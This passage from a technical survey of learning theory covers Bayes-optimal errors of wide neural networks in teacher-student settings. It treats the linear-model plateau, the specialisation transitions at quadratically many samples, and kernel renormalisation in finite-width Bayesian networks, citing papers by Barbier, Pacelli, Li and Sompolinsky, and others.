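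The swap of the remainder for noise is the difficult one. The noise is new for every example, so its contribution is a single sum over examples. The remainders of all n examples pass through the same output weights a, and averaging over a therefore produces a sum over pairs of examples. Write α for the vector of sums that reach the k hidden units when the input is x, and α′ for the one when it is x′. The contribution of a pair is proportional to

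[φ(α)ᵀφ(α′) − ραᵀφ(α′)]/k.

When x and x′ are the same example, this is an average over k units that is close to ε, by the definition of ε, and it cancels the contribution of the noise. When they are different examples, the average would have to be zero for the remainder to be exactly like noise. Both products in the bracket are about ρ² times the overlap xᵀx′/d, so their leading parts cancel. This leaves mainly the random fluctuation of the average, which is of size 1/√k.

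With n = 1,000 there are about half a million such pairs. Their contributions have random signs and are uncorrelated once the weights and inputs are fixed, so the sum grows like n and not like n². This gives n/√k, which is still much too large. The missing factor comes from the concentration of the free entropy. Each contribution in the sum multiplies (1/n) log 𝒵, and because the contributions average to zero, subtracting the mean of (1/n) log 𝒵 changes nothing. Only its fluctuations from one dataset and teacher to another then matter, and Camilli and colleagues proved that these are at most of order √(1/n + 1/d), about 0.045 for n = d = 1,000. Multiplying the two factors gives

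(n/√k) · √(1/n + 1/d) = √[(1 + n/d) n/k],

which is the term in the 2023 bound that forces n ≪ k.

To get rid of it, Camilli and colleagues added a second path inside the first. They rotated the first-layer weights gradually from an independent copy W̃ into W,

α(τ) = α sin τ + (W̃x/√d) cos τ, with τ running from 0 to π/2.

The derivative of α(τ) is Gaussian, independent of α(τ), and appears outside the activation function φ. Averaging over it gives a factor xᵀx′/d for every pair of different examples, which is about 1/√d because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. This reduces each pair's contribution from 1/√k to about 1/√(dk), which is small enough when k is proportional to d. The proof for deep networks also requires showing that each layer's outputs remain nearly orthogonal for different inputs, since they are the next layer's inputs. An odd φ ensures this, because a nonzero mean would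 give all the outputs a common component.

The second path also produces sums over three examples. For these, one step in the appendix gives the rate (1 + n/d)√n/d, which is weaker than the theorem's rate when n is larger than d. It then grows like n^1.5/d² and vanishes only for n ≪ d^(4/3), or well below 10,000 samples when d = 1,000. The two rates agree when n is proportional to d, so the proof of the conjecture is not affected. The extension up to d^1.5 is less secure, because the printed step supports it only up to d^(4/3).

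Camilli and colleagues proved separately that the free entropy concentrates. They used a standard inequality to bound its variance by its average squared gradient with respect to all the Gaussian variables. This is easy for the inputs and the noise but harder for the teacher's weights, because there are so many of them and, in a deep network, each one affects everything above it. This part of the proof assumes that all the layers have proportional sizes.

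### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The inputs and the teacher's weights have independent standard Gaussian entries. The activation function φ and the final function g must be odd and have bounded first and second derivatives. These conditions allow tanh, erf and sin(2x) but exclude ReLU and labels that are the sign of the output. The 2025 theorem covers ordinary regression, where the label is the network's output plus noise. The 2023 theorem excluded it by requiring g itself to be bounded.

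The theorem assumes a matched, Bayes-optimal student, so it does not guarantee that a network trained by gradient descent reaches the same error. A badly regularised network can do worse than ridge regression.

Both errors are averages over random teachers. Teachers whose hidden units all respond to the same two directions have practically zero probability under this distribution, so their errors do not affect the average. The theorem therefore gives no information about such targets, even when n is small.

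Each student learns from its own teacher, so the theorem does not cover a linear model trained on the network's data. Cui and colleagues' calculations do cover this case, and for ridge regression the covariance argument above gives the same answer.

### The range from d^1.5 to d²

For the running example, the proof covers at most about 31,600 samples, while the network has a million weights. When n ≫ d, the linear model predicts that the student has learned the linear part almost completely, so the error should plateau just above ε + Δ. For the sine network without label noise, the linear formula gives an error of 0.438 at 31,600 samples, compared with a floor of ε + Δ = 0.427.

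Counting information suggests that the student cannot learn the curvature in this range. With Δ = 0.1, the sine network's labels carry at most 0.9 units of information each, so 31,600 labels carry at most about 28,000. That is less than 0.03 for each of the million weights, enough to determine about 5% of their variance. The information per weight goes to zero as long as n/d² does. This is not a proof, because a student might predict well without knowing the individual weights.

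A more detailed argument comes from Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*. They studied shallow networks with k proportional to d and n ≫ d, for activation functions without a quadratic part, which include all the odd ones. In their theory the student can recover a hidden unit i of the teacher only if the ratio

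n aᵢ²/(dkE)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. Here aᵢ is the unit's output weight and E is the current optimal test error, label noise included. For the sine network, a unit of average strength has a ratio of about 0.07 at 31,600 samples and 2.3 at a million. If n grows more slowly than d², the ratio goes to zero for a typical unit, and the student does not recover it. The strongest of 1,000 units has a squared output weight about ten times the average, so it crosses the threshold about ten times earlier, but a few such units contribute very little to the output. The error should therefore stay on the plateau until n is of order d². The theory of Barbier and colleagues for the quadratic regime fits with this. In it, everything beyond the quadratic part acts as noise until the student partly recovers the teacher's weights.

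Nguyen and Barbier derived their condition heuristically, by removing one unit at a time and treating the effect of the others as Gaussian noise. They assumed that each student unit overlaps only slightly with the teacher units it does not correspond to, which they proved only for teachers with equal output weights. Their predictions agreed with simulations around d = 200 and k = 100. They noted that the few rigorous results for networks of this width, such as the 2025 theorem, all concern simpler settings. Their paper thus gives a plausible but unproven answer to the gap between d^1.5 and d² for odd activation functions.

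## What changes when samples are as many as weights

The linear model's error plateaus just above ε + Δ, but the optimal error falls to Δ with unlimited data, so the best student must eventually leave the plateau. For a random teacher whose width is proportional to d, it can start to do so when n is of order d².

### What n labels can determine

As a rule of thumb, n labels can determine at most about n unknown numbers. When n is of order d², the student learns the vector behind the linear part almost perfectly, and it becomes possible to learn the matrix behind the quadratic part. The cubic array has about d³/6 entries, still far too many to learn from this many labels.

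When n is of order d², the student can begin to learn the quadratic matrix. It may also recover the kd weights, which would give it the cubic and higher parts too. According to Barbier and colleagues, there is no other way to learn these parts from so few samples. Either learning the quadratic matrix or recovering the weights means the student no longer behaves like a linear model.

The Hermite coefficients of ReLU determine how much the error falls at each stage. If the output weights have mean zero and variance one, μ₀ adds only a constant offset to the output, which the student can estimate from the average label. The remaining variance is 0.341, of which the linear part contributes 0.250 (73%), the quadratic part 0.080 (23%) and the higher-order part 0.011 (3%). The table shows the error above the label noise Δ at each stage, with the sine network from the earlier sections for comparison.

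| What the student knows | Samples needed | Error above Δ, ReLU | Error above Δ, sin(2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant offset | a few | 0.341 | 0.500 |
| The linear part too | many times d | 0.091 | 0.427 |
| The quadratic part too, but not the weights | many times d² | 0.011 | 0.427 |
| The teacher's weights | order d² or more | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

For ReLU, recovering the weights improves on learning the quadratic matrix by only 0.011. The sine network has no quadratic part, so its student does no better than the linear model until it recovers the weights, which gives almost all of the possible improvement.

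### Quadratic units

Theorists first solved this regime for units that square their input. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the best possible error for such a network with Gaussian weights. Its output is

f(x) = xᵀSx, with S = Wᵀdiag(a)W/(d√k),

which is linear in the entries of S. Learning the network is therefore a linear regression on the products xᵢxⱼ of pairs of inputs. Ordinary ridge regression on these products would treat the 500,500 entries of S as unrelated unknowns. The Bayesian student also knows that S comes from k random rows, which fixes the distribution of its eigenvalues, and it can use this to do better. Maillard and colleagues also gave an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that estimates S in polynomial time by alternating between fitting the labels and cleaning up the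 eigenvalues of the current estimate.

With quadratic units, the student never recovers the weights, however much data it has. If all output weights are equal, multiplying W by any k × k rotation leaves WᵀW unchanged, and a Gaussian prior makes all the rotated versions equally probable. With noiseless labels, the student can still learn S exactly at some finite value of n/d², and it predicts perfectly from then on. A linear model in the products of inputs therefore remains a complete description of this network.

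### The universal phase

In January 2025, Barbier and colleagues extended the calculation to general activation functions and to first-layer weights with any distribution of mean zero and variance one. They take n/d² and k/d as fixed while all three numbers grow. When the output weights all have the same size, their formula for the optimal error amounts to

error = Δ + (μ₂²/2)m₂ + h(1) − h(q), with h(q) = μ₃²q³/6 + μ₄²q⁴/24 + …

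Here m₂ is the fraction of the quadratic part that the student has not yet learned. The overlap q measures how well each hidden unit of the student lines up with its counterpart in the teacher, from 0 for unrelated weights to 1 for identical ones. The linear part does not appear, because at this scale the student has already learned it.

For small n/d² the overlap q is zero, and the student behaves as if the labels came from a quadratic network with noise of variance Δ + h(1). The cubic and higher parts count as noise, just as the whole nonlinear remainder did when n was proportional to d. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error does not depend on how the teacher's first-layer weights are distributed. For example, weights equal to +1 or −1 give the same error curve as Gaussian weights. GAMP-RIE needs only small changes in this phase. It subtracts the estimated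 linear part from the labels, then treats the rest as the output of a quadratic network with extra noise.

The improvement in this phase is slow. If the width is much larger than d, the quadratic matrix looks like a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, and m₂ obeys an equation like the one for the linear part:

m₂ = 1/(1 + (2n/d²)τ/(Δ + h(1) + τm₂)), with τ = μ₂²/2.

For ReLU with d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, this gives an excess error, beyond the label noise, of 0.085 at 100,000 samples, 0.050 at a million and 0.017 at ten million. At a million samples, the student has learned only about half of the quadratic part. A narrower network does somewhat better because the eigenvalues of its matrix are less like those of a Gaussian matrix.

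### Odd activation functions

For an odd function such as tanh or sin(2x), μ₂ is zero and h(1) is simply ε, the variance of everything nonlinear. While q is zero, the formula therefore reduces to

error = Δ + ε,

which is exactly the floor of the linear model. It follows that the linear prediction should last until the student's units begin to align with the teacher's, a change that Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. This extends the linear picture well beyond the proved range, up to sample sizes comparable to the number of weights.

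The October 2025 paper by Barbier and colleagues supports this. For tanh(2x) and for a purely cubic activation, the error is constant up to the transition and then drops suddenly. They also note that their curves at n/d² near zero join the earlier curves of Cui and colleagues at large n/d, as they should if the student has learned only the linear part. They conjecture that their theory is exact when μ₂ = 0 and have a partial proof for a special case, but they make no such claim for other activation functions.

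### When the student recovers the weights

To locate the transition, Barbier and colleagues compute the free entropy of two solutions, one with q = 0 and one with q > 0, and take the larger. For an odd activation function, Gaussian first-layer weights and output weights of equal size, the comparison simplifies. The specialised solution wins when some q > 0 satisfies

n ln[(Δ + ε)/(Δ + ε − h(q))] ≥ kd[−q − ln(1 − q)].

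The left side is the gain from fitting n labels better, and the right side is the penalty for restricting the kd weights to those with overlap q. For small q, the gain grows like q³ and the penalty like q²/2, so a student whose weights overlap slightly with the teacher's always does worse than one with no overlap. The overlap therefore cannot grow gradually from zero and has to jump.

For the sine network with d = k = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the condition first holds at about 1.95 million samples, or about two per weight. At that point the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.92, and the optimal error falls from 0.527 to about 0.23. With fewer samples, the best possible student is no better than a linear model, even when there are more samples than weights.

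The distribution of the weights matters after the transition. Gaussian weights take infinitely many values, so the overlap approaches 1 only as a power of the number of samples. For weights of ±1 it approaches 1 exponentially fast, and the error drops accordingly. The universal phase must end for ±1 weights because each contains at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, while the information per weight in the universal formula grows without bound. These weights can therefore specialise even with purely quadratic units, whereas Gaussian weights specialise only if the activation function has a cubic or higher part.

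ReLU has such a part, but it is small, so label noise can hide it until there are many samples per weight. With k = d/2, all output weights equal to 1 and Δ = 0.1, the predicted transition is at n ≈ 5.5d², or about 11 samples per weight. With Δ = 10⁻⁴, it is at about 0.5d², or one sample per weight.

### How well the theory is supported

All of these formulas are heuristic. They rely on the replica method and on the assumption that the outputs of the teacher and of several posterior draws at a new input are jointly Gaussian. The January paper uses a different approximation for the quadratic matrix in each phase and joins the two by comparing free entropies. The October paper treats both phases in a single calculation, which agrees better with simulations. However, when the width is smaller than about d, its equations seem to predict specialisation for quadratic units with Gaussian weights,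 where a rigorous result confirms that it never occurs. Barbier and colleagues suspect numerical error, since the two free entropies differ by at most about 1%, but they cannot rule out a fault in the theory.

The main evidence comes from simulations. In one set, Barbier and colleagues used first-layer weights of ±1, polynomial activations, d = 150 and k = 75. They sampled weights from the posterior, starting at the teacher's own weights, and the errors, averaged over 16 datasets, followed the specialised curve. In another set, with d = 200 and k = 100, they also started at the teacher's weights and tracked the overlap. It fell to zero at n = 0.5d², while at n = 5d² the sampler stayed aligned. Both final overlaps matched the theory. They saw small deviations near the transition for ReLU, and could not say whether these come from the finite size of the networks.

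Barbier and colleagues also tested the Gaussian assumption. For a ReLU network with d = 300 and 270,000 samples, the distributions of the teacher's output and of the part of the student's output unrelated to it were close to the predicted bell curves. In another test, they replaced the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels, while a random tanh network still produced the labels. A version of the theory that uses only the covariance of the inputs predicted the optimal error well, except when n/d² was small. They attribute that gap to a few directions along which the images vary much more than along others. So the results do not depend on independent Gaussian inputs, though they still depend on a random teacher.

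### Finding the better solution

Starting a sampler at the teacher's weights shows that a specialised solution exists and is stable, but a learner in practice has to start elsewhere. Barbier and colleagues tried random starts with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients to move through the space of weights. For both ReLU and tanh(2x), with enough samples for the specialised solution to be the better one, the sampler quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then stalled. It left this plateau only after a time that seems to grow exponentially with d.

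Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, behaves similarly. Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU networks with k = d/2, n = 5d² and almost noiseless labels, which is ten samples per weight and ten times the predicted threshold. For each dimension they chose the best batch size and counted the updates until the test error fell below a value that only a specialising student can reach. When the output weights were all 1 or randomly ±1, an exponential in d fitted the counts better than a power of d. When the output weights were Gaussian, neither fit was clearly better. These fits cannot prove that the time is exponential, because they cover only a limited range of dimensions and two algorithms.

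The height of the plateau depends on the activation function. For tanh(2x), Adam stalls at the error of the linear model. For ReLU, it stalls at about twice the universal error, after subtracting the label noise. This factor of two is expected for a single draw from the posterior. The teacher's output and the output of one draw behave like two independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance, while the error of the posterior mean equals the variance. An average of s draws has (s + 1)/s times the optimal excess error. Barbier and colleagues checked this with ReLU students wider than the teacher. A student with 500 hidden units, learning from a teacher with 100, reached the error predicted for an average of five draws. The extra width brought the student closer to the universal error but did not help it specialise.

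So for odd activation functions, the linear picture may describe trained networks for much longer than it describes the best possible student. The tanh experiment with Adam also used ten samples per weight, and the network still spent a long time at the error of a linear model before it improved. If the time to escape is exponential in d, a large network trained on this kind of target would stay at that error. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time method does better than the universal error when the plateau is present.

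Earlier experiments by Cui and colleagues were more encouraging. When they increased n faster than d, ridge regression and kernel methods were no longer optimal. Networks trained by gradient descent overtook them and came close to zero test error once n was of order d². These results need not conflict with the evidence for hardness. The teachers had Gaussian output weights, and Barbier and colleagues found no clear sign of exponential time in that case. Exponential time can also be too short to notice at sizes small enough to simulate. The experiments do show that at practical sizes the linear picture can fail for ordinary training as well as for an ideal student.

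### Units of unequal strength

Gaussian output weights probably make learning easier because they give some hidden units large output weights, and the student can recover those units from fewer samples. In one experiment, Barbier and colleagues let the output weights take the values ±1/√5 and ±3/√5. The strong units, which contribute nine times as much variance as the weak ones, specialised first and produced most of the drop in error. For tanh(2x) with k = d/2, the weak units specialised at around n = 5d², which reduced the error only slightly further.

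Gaussian output weights have no largest value, so in the limit of large networks a few units specialise at any fixed ratio n/d², and the optimal error falls gradually from its plateau. For the sine network, Nguyen and Barbier's condition for recovering a single unit is that naᵢ²/(dkE) exceeds about 4.9. With d = k = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, only about one unit in a thousand meets this condition at 250,000 samples. At 500,000 samples about 3% do, and they account for nearly a fifth of the total squared output weight. The optimal error has then fallen from 0.527 to roughly 0.48, so the linear model is already measurably worse than the optimum at one sample for every two weights, although the difference is still small.

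Nguyen and Barbier study teachers whose units differ much more in strength. They order the units by strength and let the output weight of unit i be proportional to i^(−β), with β > 1/2. The squared weights then have a finite sum, so the first few units keep a fixed share of the variance however wide the network is. For β = 1, the strongest unit accounts for about 61% of the variance. The condition for recovering it is therefore met when n is some constant times d, and the network stops behaving like a linear model at a sample size much smaller than d². This teacher has a million weights like the others, but in effect it is close to a target that depends on a few directions.

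The student recovers the units one after another, and each one causes a jump in its overlap and a drop in the error. The number of units it can recover follows from the same condition. Leaving out constants, and taking the label noise as fixed, unit i is recoverable when

(n/d) i^(−2β) ≥ 1,

so the student can recover the first k_c ≈ (n/d)^(1/(2β)) units. The error has two parts. Each recovered unit still has d weights that the student knows imperfectly, which costs about d/n per unit, or k_c d/n in total. The units that the student has not recovered contribute the sum of their squared output weights, about k_c^(1 − 2β), which is of the same order. The error above the label noise therefore shrinks like

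k_c d/n ≈ (n/d)^(1/(2β) − 1).

For β = 1 this is √(d/n), so halving the error takes four times as much data. Once the student has recovered all k units, which happens when n is of order k^(2β)d, k_c stops growing and the error falls like 1/n. With β = 1 and the network sizes Nguyen and Barbier simulated, d = 200 and k = 100, that threshold is of order two million samples, or 100 per weight.

Networks trained with Adam on such targets showed the two predicted exponents, with errors slightly above the optimum. The best student was often narrower than the teacher. At two samples per weight, a narrower student did better than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student's extra units had nothing learnable to fit and fit noise instead. The best width was close to k_c.

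These results are as heuristic as the recovery condition they rely on, and they also require μ₂ = 0. Nguyen and Barbier compared the theoretical curves with a sampler that started with the first k_c units already set to the teacher's values, so the agreement supports the formula for the best possible error. The evidence that a student can reach that error from a random start comes from the Adam experiments.

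### Deeper networks

A student with two hidden layers can learn the product W₂W₁ of its two weight matrices as well as the individual layers. The inner activation function has a linear part, so part of the signal passes through the first layer linearly and reaches the second layer through this product. The product has d entries for each unit in the second layer, which is again of order d² in total. Barbier and colleagues found that a student can partly learn the product without recovering either factor, much as a shallow ReLU network can learn its quadratic matrix without recovering W. For odd activation functions, a deep student can therefore beat the linear model before any layer has specialised, which a shallow student cannot do.

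The layers then specialise in order from input to output. In the equations, the second layer can align with the teacher's only if the first already has. In simulations with d = 200, two hidden layers of 100 units, a rescaled tanh(2x) and Gaussian output weights, the first layer specialised first, and the second followed around n = 2.8d². When all output weights were equal, the student learned the product and the second layer together in one sharp jump. Deeper teachers also needed more data, so depth makes the target harder here, as in the proportional regime.

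For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues considered only activation functions with no linear or quadratic part, which excludes the standard choices. With these activations, all layers specialise at the same point. They regard the restriction as a convenience that keeps the number of matrix products in the formulas manageable. They are confident the result is exact for these activations but have not proved it.

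Nguyen and Barbier also considered two hidden layers with unequal output weights, starting from the formula of Barbier and colleagues. If the first hidden layer has k₁ units, the student recovers no features until n is of order k₁d, whatever the output weights are. It then recovers the first layer and the strongest units of the second in a single jump, and for larger n the error falls like k₁d/n. When a shallow teacher has a few dominant units, the student recovers some of them from only about d samples. But with two hidden layers, it can't recover any second-layer unit without the whole first layer, because every second-layer unit depends on it.

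## Bayesian networks whose width is comparable to the sample size

The theory so far has relied on a teacher with random weights. Another group of theorists, mostly statistical physicists, take the dataset as fixed, whether it contains random numbers or labelled photographs. They ask what error a Bayesian network makes on new inputs when the number of samples n is proportional to the width k. *A data-agnostic statistical mechanics approach for studying deep neural networks* (Pacelli, 2023) gives two reasons for using a fixed dataset: simple assumptions about the data are unrealistic for images, and averaging over datasets is very hard for deep networks. In this setting the linear model is a kernel method.

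The network has Gaussian weights before training. After training, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to

(prior probability) · exp(−Σ(y − f(x))²/2T).

The temperature T corresponds to the label noise Δ in the earlier sections. As T goes to zero, only networks that fit every label exactly remain. These theorists usually report the average error of a single network drawn from the posterior, which is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions across draws. Nobody thinks random networks generated the labels of real photographs, so the mean prediction need not be optimal.

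### The infinite-width limit

Suppose that the first-layer weights W are fixed and only the output weights a are random. The outputs at any set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is

K_W(x, x′) = (1/k) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d) φ(wᵢ·x′/√d).

If k grows while n stays fixed, this average over hidden units converges to its expected value K(x, x′), which depends on the activation function and the inputs but not on W or the labels. Let K also stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, κ for the n values between a new input and the training inputs, and κ₀ for the kernel of the new input with itself. The posterior then has

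mean = κᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y and variance = κ₀ − κᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹κ.

The mean is kernel ridge regression with penalty T, and the hidden units do not adapt to the task.

For the activation erf(x/√2) and inputs of squared length d, the kernel is (2/π)arcsin(r/2), where r is the overlap of the two inputs. Random inputs have tiny overlaps, so K is nearly ρ²r with an extra ε on the diagonal, which again gives the linear model plus noise. Photographs overlap much more, so the kernel can learn functions that are not linear in x.

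The limit fails when n is comparable to k. Each entry of K_W differs from the corresponding entry of K by only about 1/√k, but the n² differences together shift the eigenvalues by amounts that do not vanish. If n is larger than k, K_W has no inverse, although K usually does.

### Deep linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved the case φ(z) = z exactly for large networks. Such a network can represent only linear functions of x, but its output depends on products of weights, so the posterior over the weights is complicated.

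With one hidden layer, a short argument gives the result. For fixed output weights a, the vector aᵀW consists of d independent Gaussian numbers of variance |a|². The network's outputs therefore have covariance QK, where

Q = |a|²/k

and K is the linear kernel xᵀx′/d. The million first-layer weights of the running example now matter only through one number. Under the prior, Q is an average of k squared Gaussians, so it lies close to 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/k), or 0.045 for k = 1,000. Multiplying this prior by the probability of the labels under the kernel QK gives a posterior for Q proportional to exp(−kS(Q)/2), up to negligible terms, where

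S(Q) = Q − ln Q + (1/k) ln det(QK + T·I) + (1/k) yᵀ(QK + T·I)⁻¹y.

Physicists call S the effective action. The terms Q − ln Q come from the prior, and their sum is smallest at Q = 1. The other two terms are sums over n examples divided by k. They vanish when n is much smaller than k, which recovers the infinite-width limit. When n/k is fixed, they move the minimum of S, and nearly all the posterior probability lies close to the new minimum because of the factor k in the exponent.

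At zero temperature the minimum has a simple formula. With c = n/k and s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n,

Q = ½[1 − c + √((1 − c)² + 4cs)].

The number s compares the labels with typical outputs of the infinite-width prior. If the labels are typical outputs of this prior, s is close to 1 and there is no rescaling.

| n/k | Q for s = 0.25 | Q for s = 1 | Q for s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
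| 10 | 0.27 | 1 | 3.26 |

As n/k grows, Q approaches s, the kernel scale that makes the labels most probable. Training a network of finite width therefore amounts to estimating the kernel's scale from the data, starting from a prior guess of 1 that has more influence the wider the network is. The middle column also covers the random teachers of the earlier sections, whose labels come from the prior.

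At zero temperature, the mean prediction is κᵀK⁻¹y, which does not depend on Q, while the variance is proportional to Q. A finite network therefore has a lower average error than an infinite one when s is below 1 and a higher one when s is above 1. Averaging the predictions of many draws would remove the effect of width.

For L hidden layers of equal width, Li and Sompolinsky integrated out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. With a prior variance of 1, the kernel's total factor is u^L, where u solves

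1 − u = c(1 − s/u^L).

As L grows, u tends to 1 and u^L tends to s, whatever the ratio n/k. But in the infinite-width theory, the size of the output explodes or vanishes with depth unless the prior variance is exactly 1. The zero-temperature formulas assume n < d, because otherwise no linear function fits arbitrary labels.

### One nonlinear hidden layer

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, obtained the same action for a nonlinear hidden layer, with the nonlinear kernel in place of the linear one. The formula for Q carries over too. For fixed output weights, the covariance of the outputs is still QK, but the outputs are no longer exactly Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues treated them as Gaussian and conjectured that the resulting theory is exact when n and k grow in proportion.

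The assumption is that, for one hidden unit with random weights, a weighted sum of its outputs over the n training examples is Gaussian. This resembles the Gaussian equivalence used earlier, except that here the weights are random and the inputs are fixed. Pacelli and colleagues justified it with the Breuer–Major theorem, a central limit theorem for nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian numbers. One condition of the theorem is that, for each example, the sum of the R-th powers of its correlations with all the others stays bounded. Here R is the degree of the lowest Hermite term of φ, which is 1 for erf and ReLU. For random inputs this sum is about n/d^(R/2), so with R = 1 the theorem covers only about √d examples, or about 32 when d = 1,000.

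Pacelli and colleagues consider this limit too pessimistic. A linear activation also has R = 1, for which the result holds when n is proportional to d. They also derived the same action for φ(z) = z + z² without using the theorem. A second gap arises when one coefficient in the sum is much larger than the rest. The sum is then essentially the unit's output on a single example, which is not Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues assumed that such cases contribute negligibly.

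No proof closes these gaps, so the evidence comes from sampling. In *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024), Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues trained erf networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10) with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with noise added so that it samples from the posterior. Some runs lasted 50 million updates. With 1,000 training examples, the measured test errors closely followed the predicted curves over a range of widths and temperatures, with small deviations for narrow networks. As the width grew, the error approached its infinite-width value from below on MNIST and from above on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 curves for two temperatures also crossed at a certain width, as the theory predicted.

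These tests support the theory in cases where networks can fit the training data. Pacelli and colleagues do not expect the theory to hold when n is much larger than k, so the bottom row of the table is reliable only for linear networks.

### Why one factor only retunes the penalty

At any temperature, rescaling the kernel by Q gives the mean prediction

κᵀ(K + (T/Q)·I)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression with the original kernel and a penalty of T/Q instead of T, so the finite-width network still matches a linear method. The variance also changes as if the output weights had a prior variance of Q instead of 1, so an infinitely wide network with that prior would make the same predictions. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* that a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output cannot beat an infinite-width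 kernel with a well-chosen prior.

The hidden layer does learn something. At zero temperature, Aiudi and colleagues found that training changes the average of K_W(x, x′) by

(yy′/Q − K(x, x′))/k,

where y and y′ are the labels of two training examples. Pairs with the same label become slightly more similar. With k = 1,000 the change is about a thousandth per pair. Aiudi and colleagues trained tanh networks on random inputs with n = k, and the change shrank with width at the predicted rate. They used Adam, so this held even though the theory describes only draws from the posterior.

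They listed several reasons their conclusion might not hold for a fully connected network. Ordinary training may find solutions that are rare in the posterior. Scaling down the output changes the problem. When n is comparable to the total number of weights, the higher-order terms that the theory omits may matter, as they do when a student recovers its teacher's units.

### Deeper nonlinear networks

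Networks with several nonlinear layers require more approximations. Pacelli and colleagues extended their calculation to any fixed depth by also neglecting correlations between units of the same layer. Each layer's factor then enters the kernel function of the next layer. With erf activations, this changes the kernel's shape as well as its size.

In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that K_W fluctuates in nonlinear layers as it does in linear ones, where it follows a Wishart distribution (the distribution of a covariance matrix estimated from k Gaussian samples). Under this assumption, the deep network's kernel is the infinite-width kernel multiplied by one factor per layer. For ReLU, this reproduces a formula that Li and Sompolinsky had proposed on heuristic grounds.

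Any such assumption must be accurate for networks that are far from typical. For k = 1,000, the value Q = 0.5 is 11 standard deviations from the prior mean, and its prior probability is around e⁻⁹⁷. An ordinary central limit theorem describes only typical fluctuations. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues therefore measured the tails for networks with n = k between 50 and 500, using a sampling method that favours rare values of Q. The tails had the predicted lopsided shape. With three and five hidden layers, deviations from the prediction were small for erf and larger for ReLU.

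They then sampled trained networks with 200 erf units per layer on MNIST, and the theory accounted for 99.9% of the variation in test error across depths and dataset sizes. The theory agreed well with the samples up to about ten hidden layers, but less well when both the depth and the dataset were large. Beyond five layers, the posterior could also have metastable states, in which a sampler may stay for a long time.

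### Several outputs

An infinitely wide network with D outputs behaves like D separate networks. At finite width, the shared hidden units couple the outputs, and the factor Q becomes a D × D matrix. Li and Sompolinsky derived this for linear networks, and Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues tested it for nonlinear ones in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (2024). Each entry of Q is the overlap between the output weights of two outputs, divided by k, so a simulation can measure it directly.

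For ten-class CIFAR10 with n = k = 1,000, the measured overlaps between output weights matched the predictions. The overlaps between the weights for cars, ships and trucks were about −0.1. Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues suggested that similar classes produce similar hidden activity, so the network needs opposing output weights to tell them apart. At n/k = 0.1 the overlaps were very small.

The result is still close to ridge regression. Each eigenvector of Q defines a combination of the outputs, and the mean prediction for that combination has its own penalty, T divided by the eigenvalue. So there are D retuned penalties instead of one. At zero temperature the mean prediction is again the same as for an infinitely wide network.

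Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues also compared tuned ReLU networks, trained with Adam, to the best infinite-width kernels on CIFAR10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks did no better than the kernels, and slightly worse on CIFAR10 at about 15 samples per hidden unit. Adam's results no longer matched the Bayesian theory on a synthetic dataset with only 12 input dimensions, where n was much larger than d.

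### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of an image. Its kernel has a component K^{ij}(x, x′) for each pair of patches, which compares patch i of one image with patch j of the other. With m patches, Aiudi and colleagues found the finite-width kernel

(1/m) Σ_{ij} Q_ij K^{ij}(x, x′).

In the infinite-width limit Q is the identity matrix, so every patch counts equally and the network compares only patches in the same position. At finite width, to first order in the ratio of n to the number of filters, Q_ij rises when the similarity between patches i and j correlates with similarity between the labels. For a 28 × 28 image and non-overlapping 7 × 7 filters there are 16 patches, and Q has 136 distinct entries. These entries change the shape of the kernel, so Q no longer cancels from the mean prediction, even at zero temperature. If each patch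 has its own filter instead of sharing one across positions, only the 16 diagonal entries remain.

Aiudi and colleagues compared fully connected and convolutional networks on 500 CIFAR10 images of cars and planes, with strong regularisation of the output weights. The fully connected network's error fell steadily with width and was lowest in the infinite-width limit. Convolutional networks did best with about 50 filters and got worse as they approached their infinite-width limit. A convolutional network of finite width thus still has the form of a kernel method, but its kernel depends on the labels and can't be reproduced by tuning the penalty of the infinite-width kernel.

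Baglioni, Keup and colleagues extended the matrix Q to several convolutional layers. They needed a further approximation because averaging over the positions in a filter changes how the kernel fluctuates, even for linear units.

### Small output weights

Mean-field scaling multiplies the network's output by 1/k instead of 1/√k. In the Bayesian setting, this is equivalent to reducing the prior variance of the output weights from 1 to 1/k. Networks drawn from the prior then typically have outputs of size 1/√k, which is far too small to fit ordinary labels.

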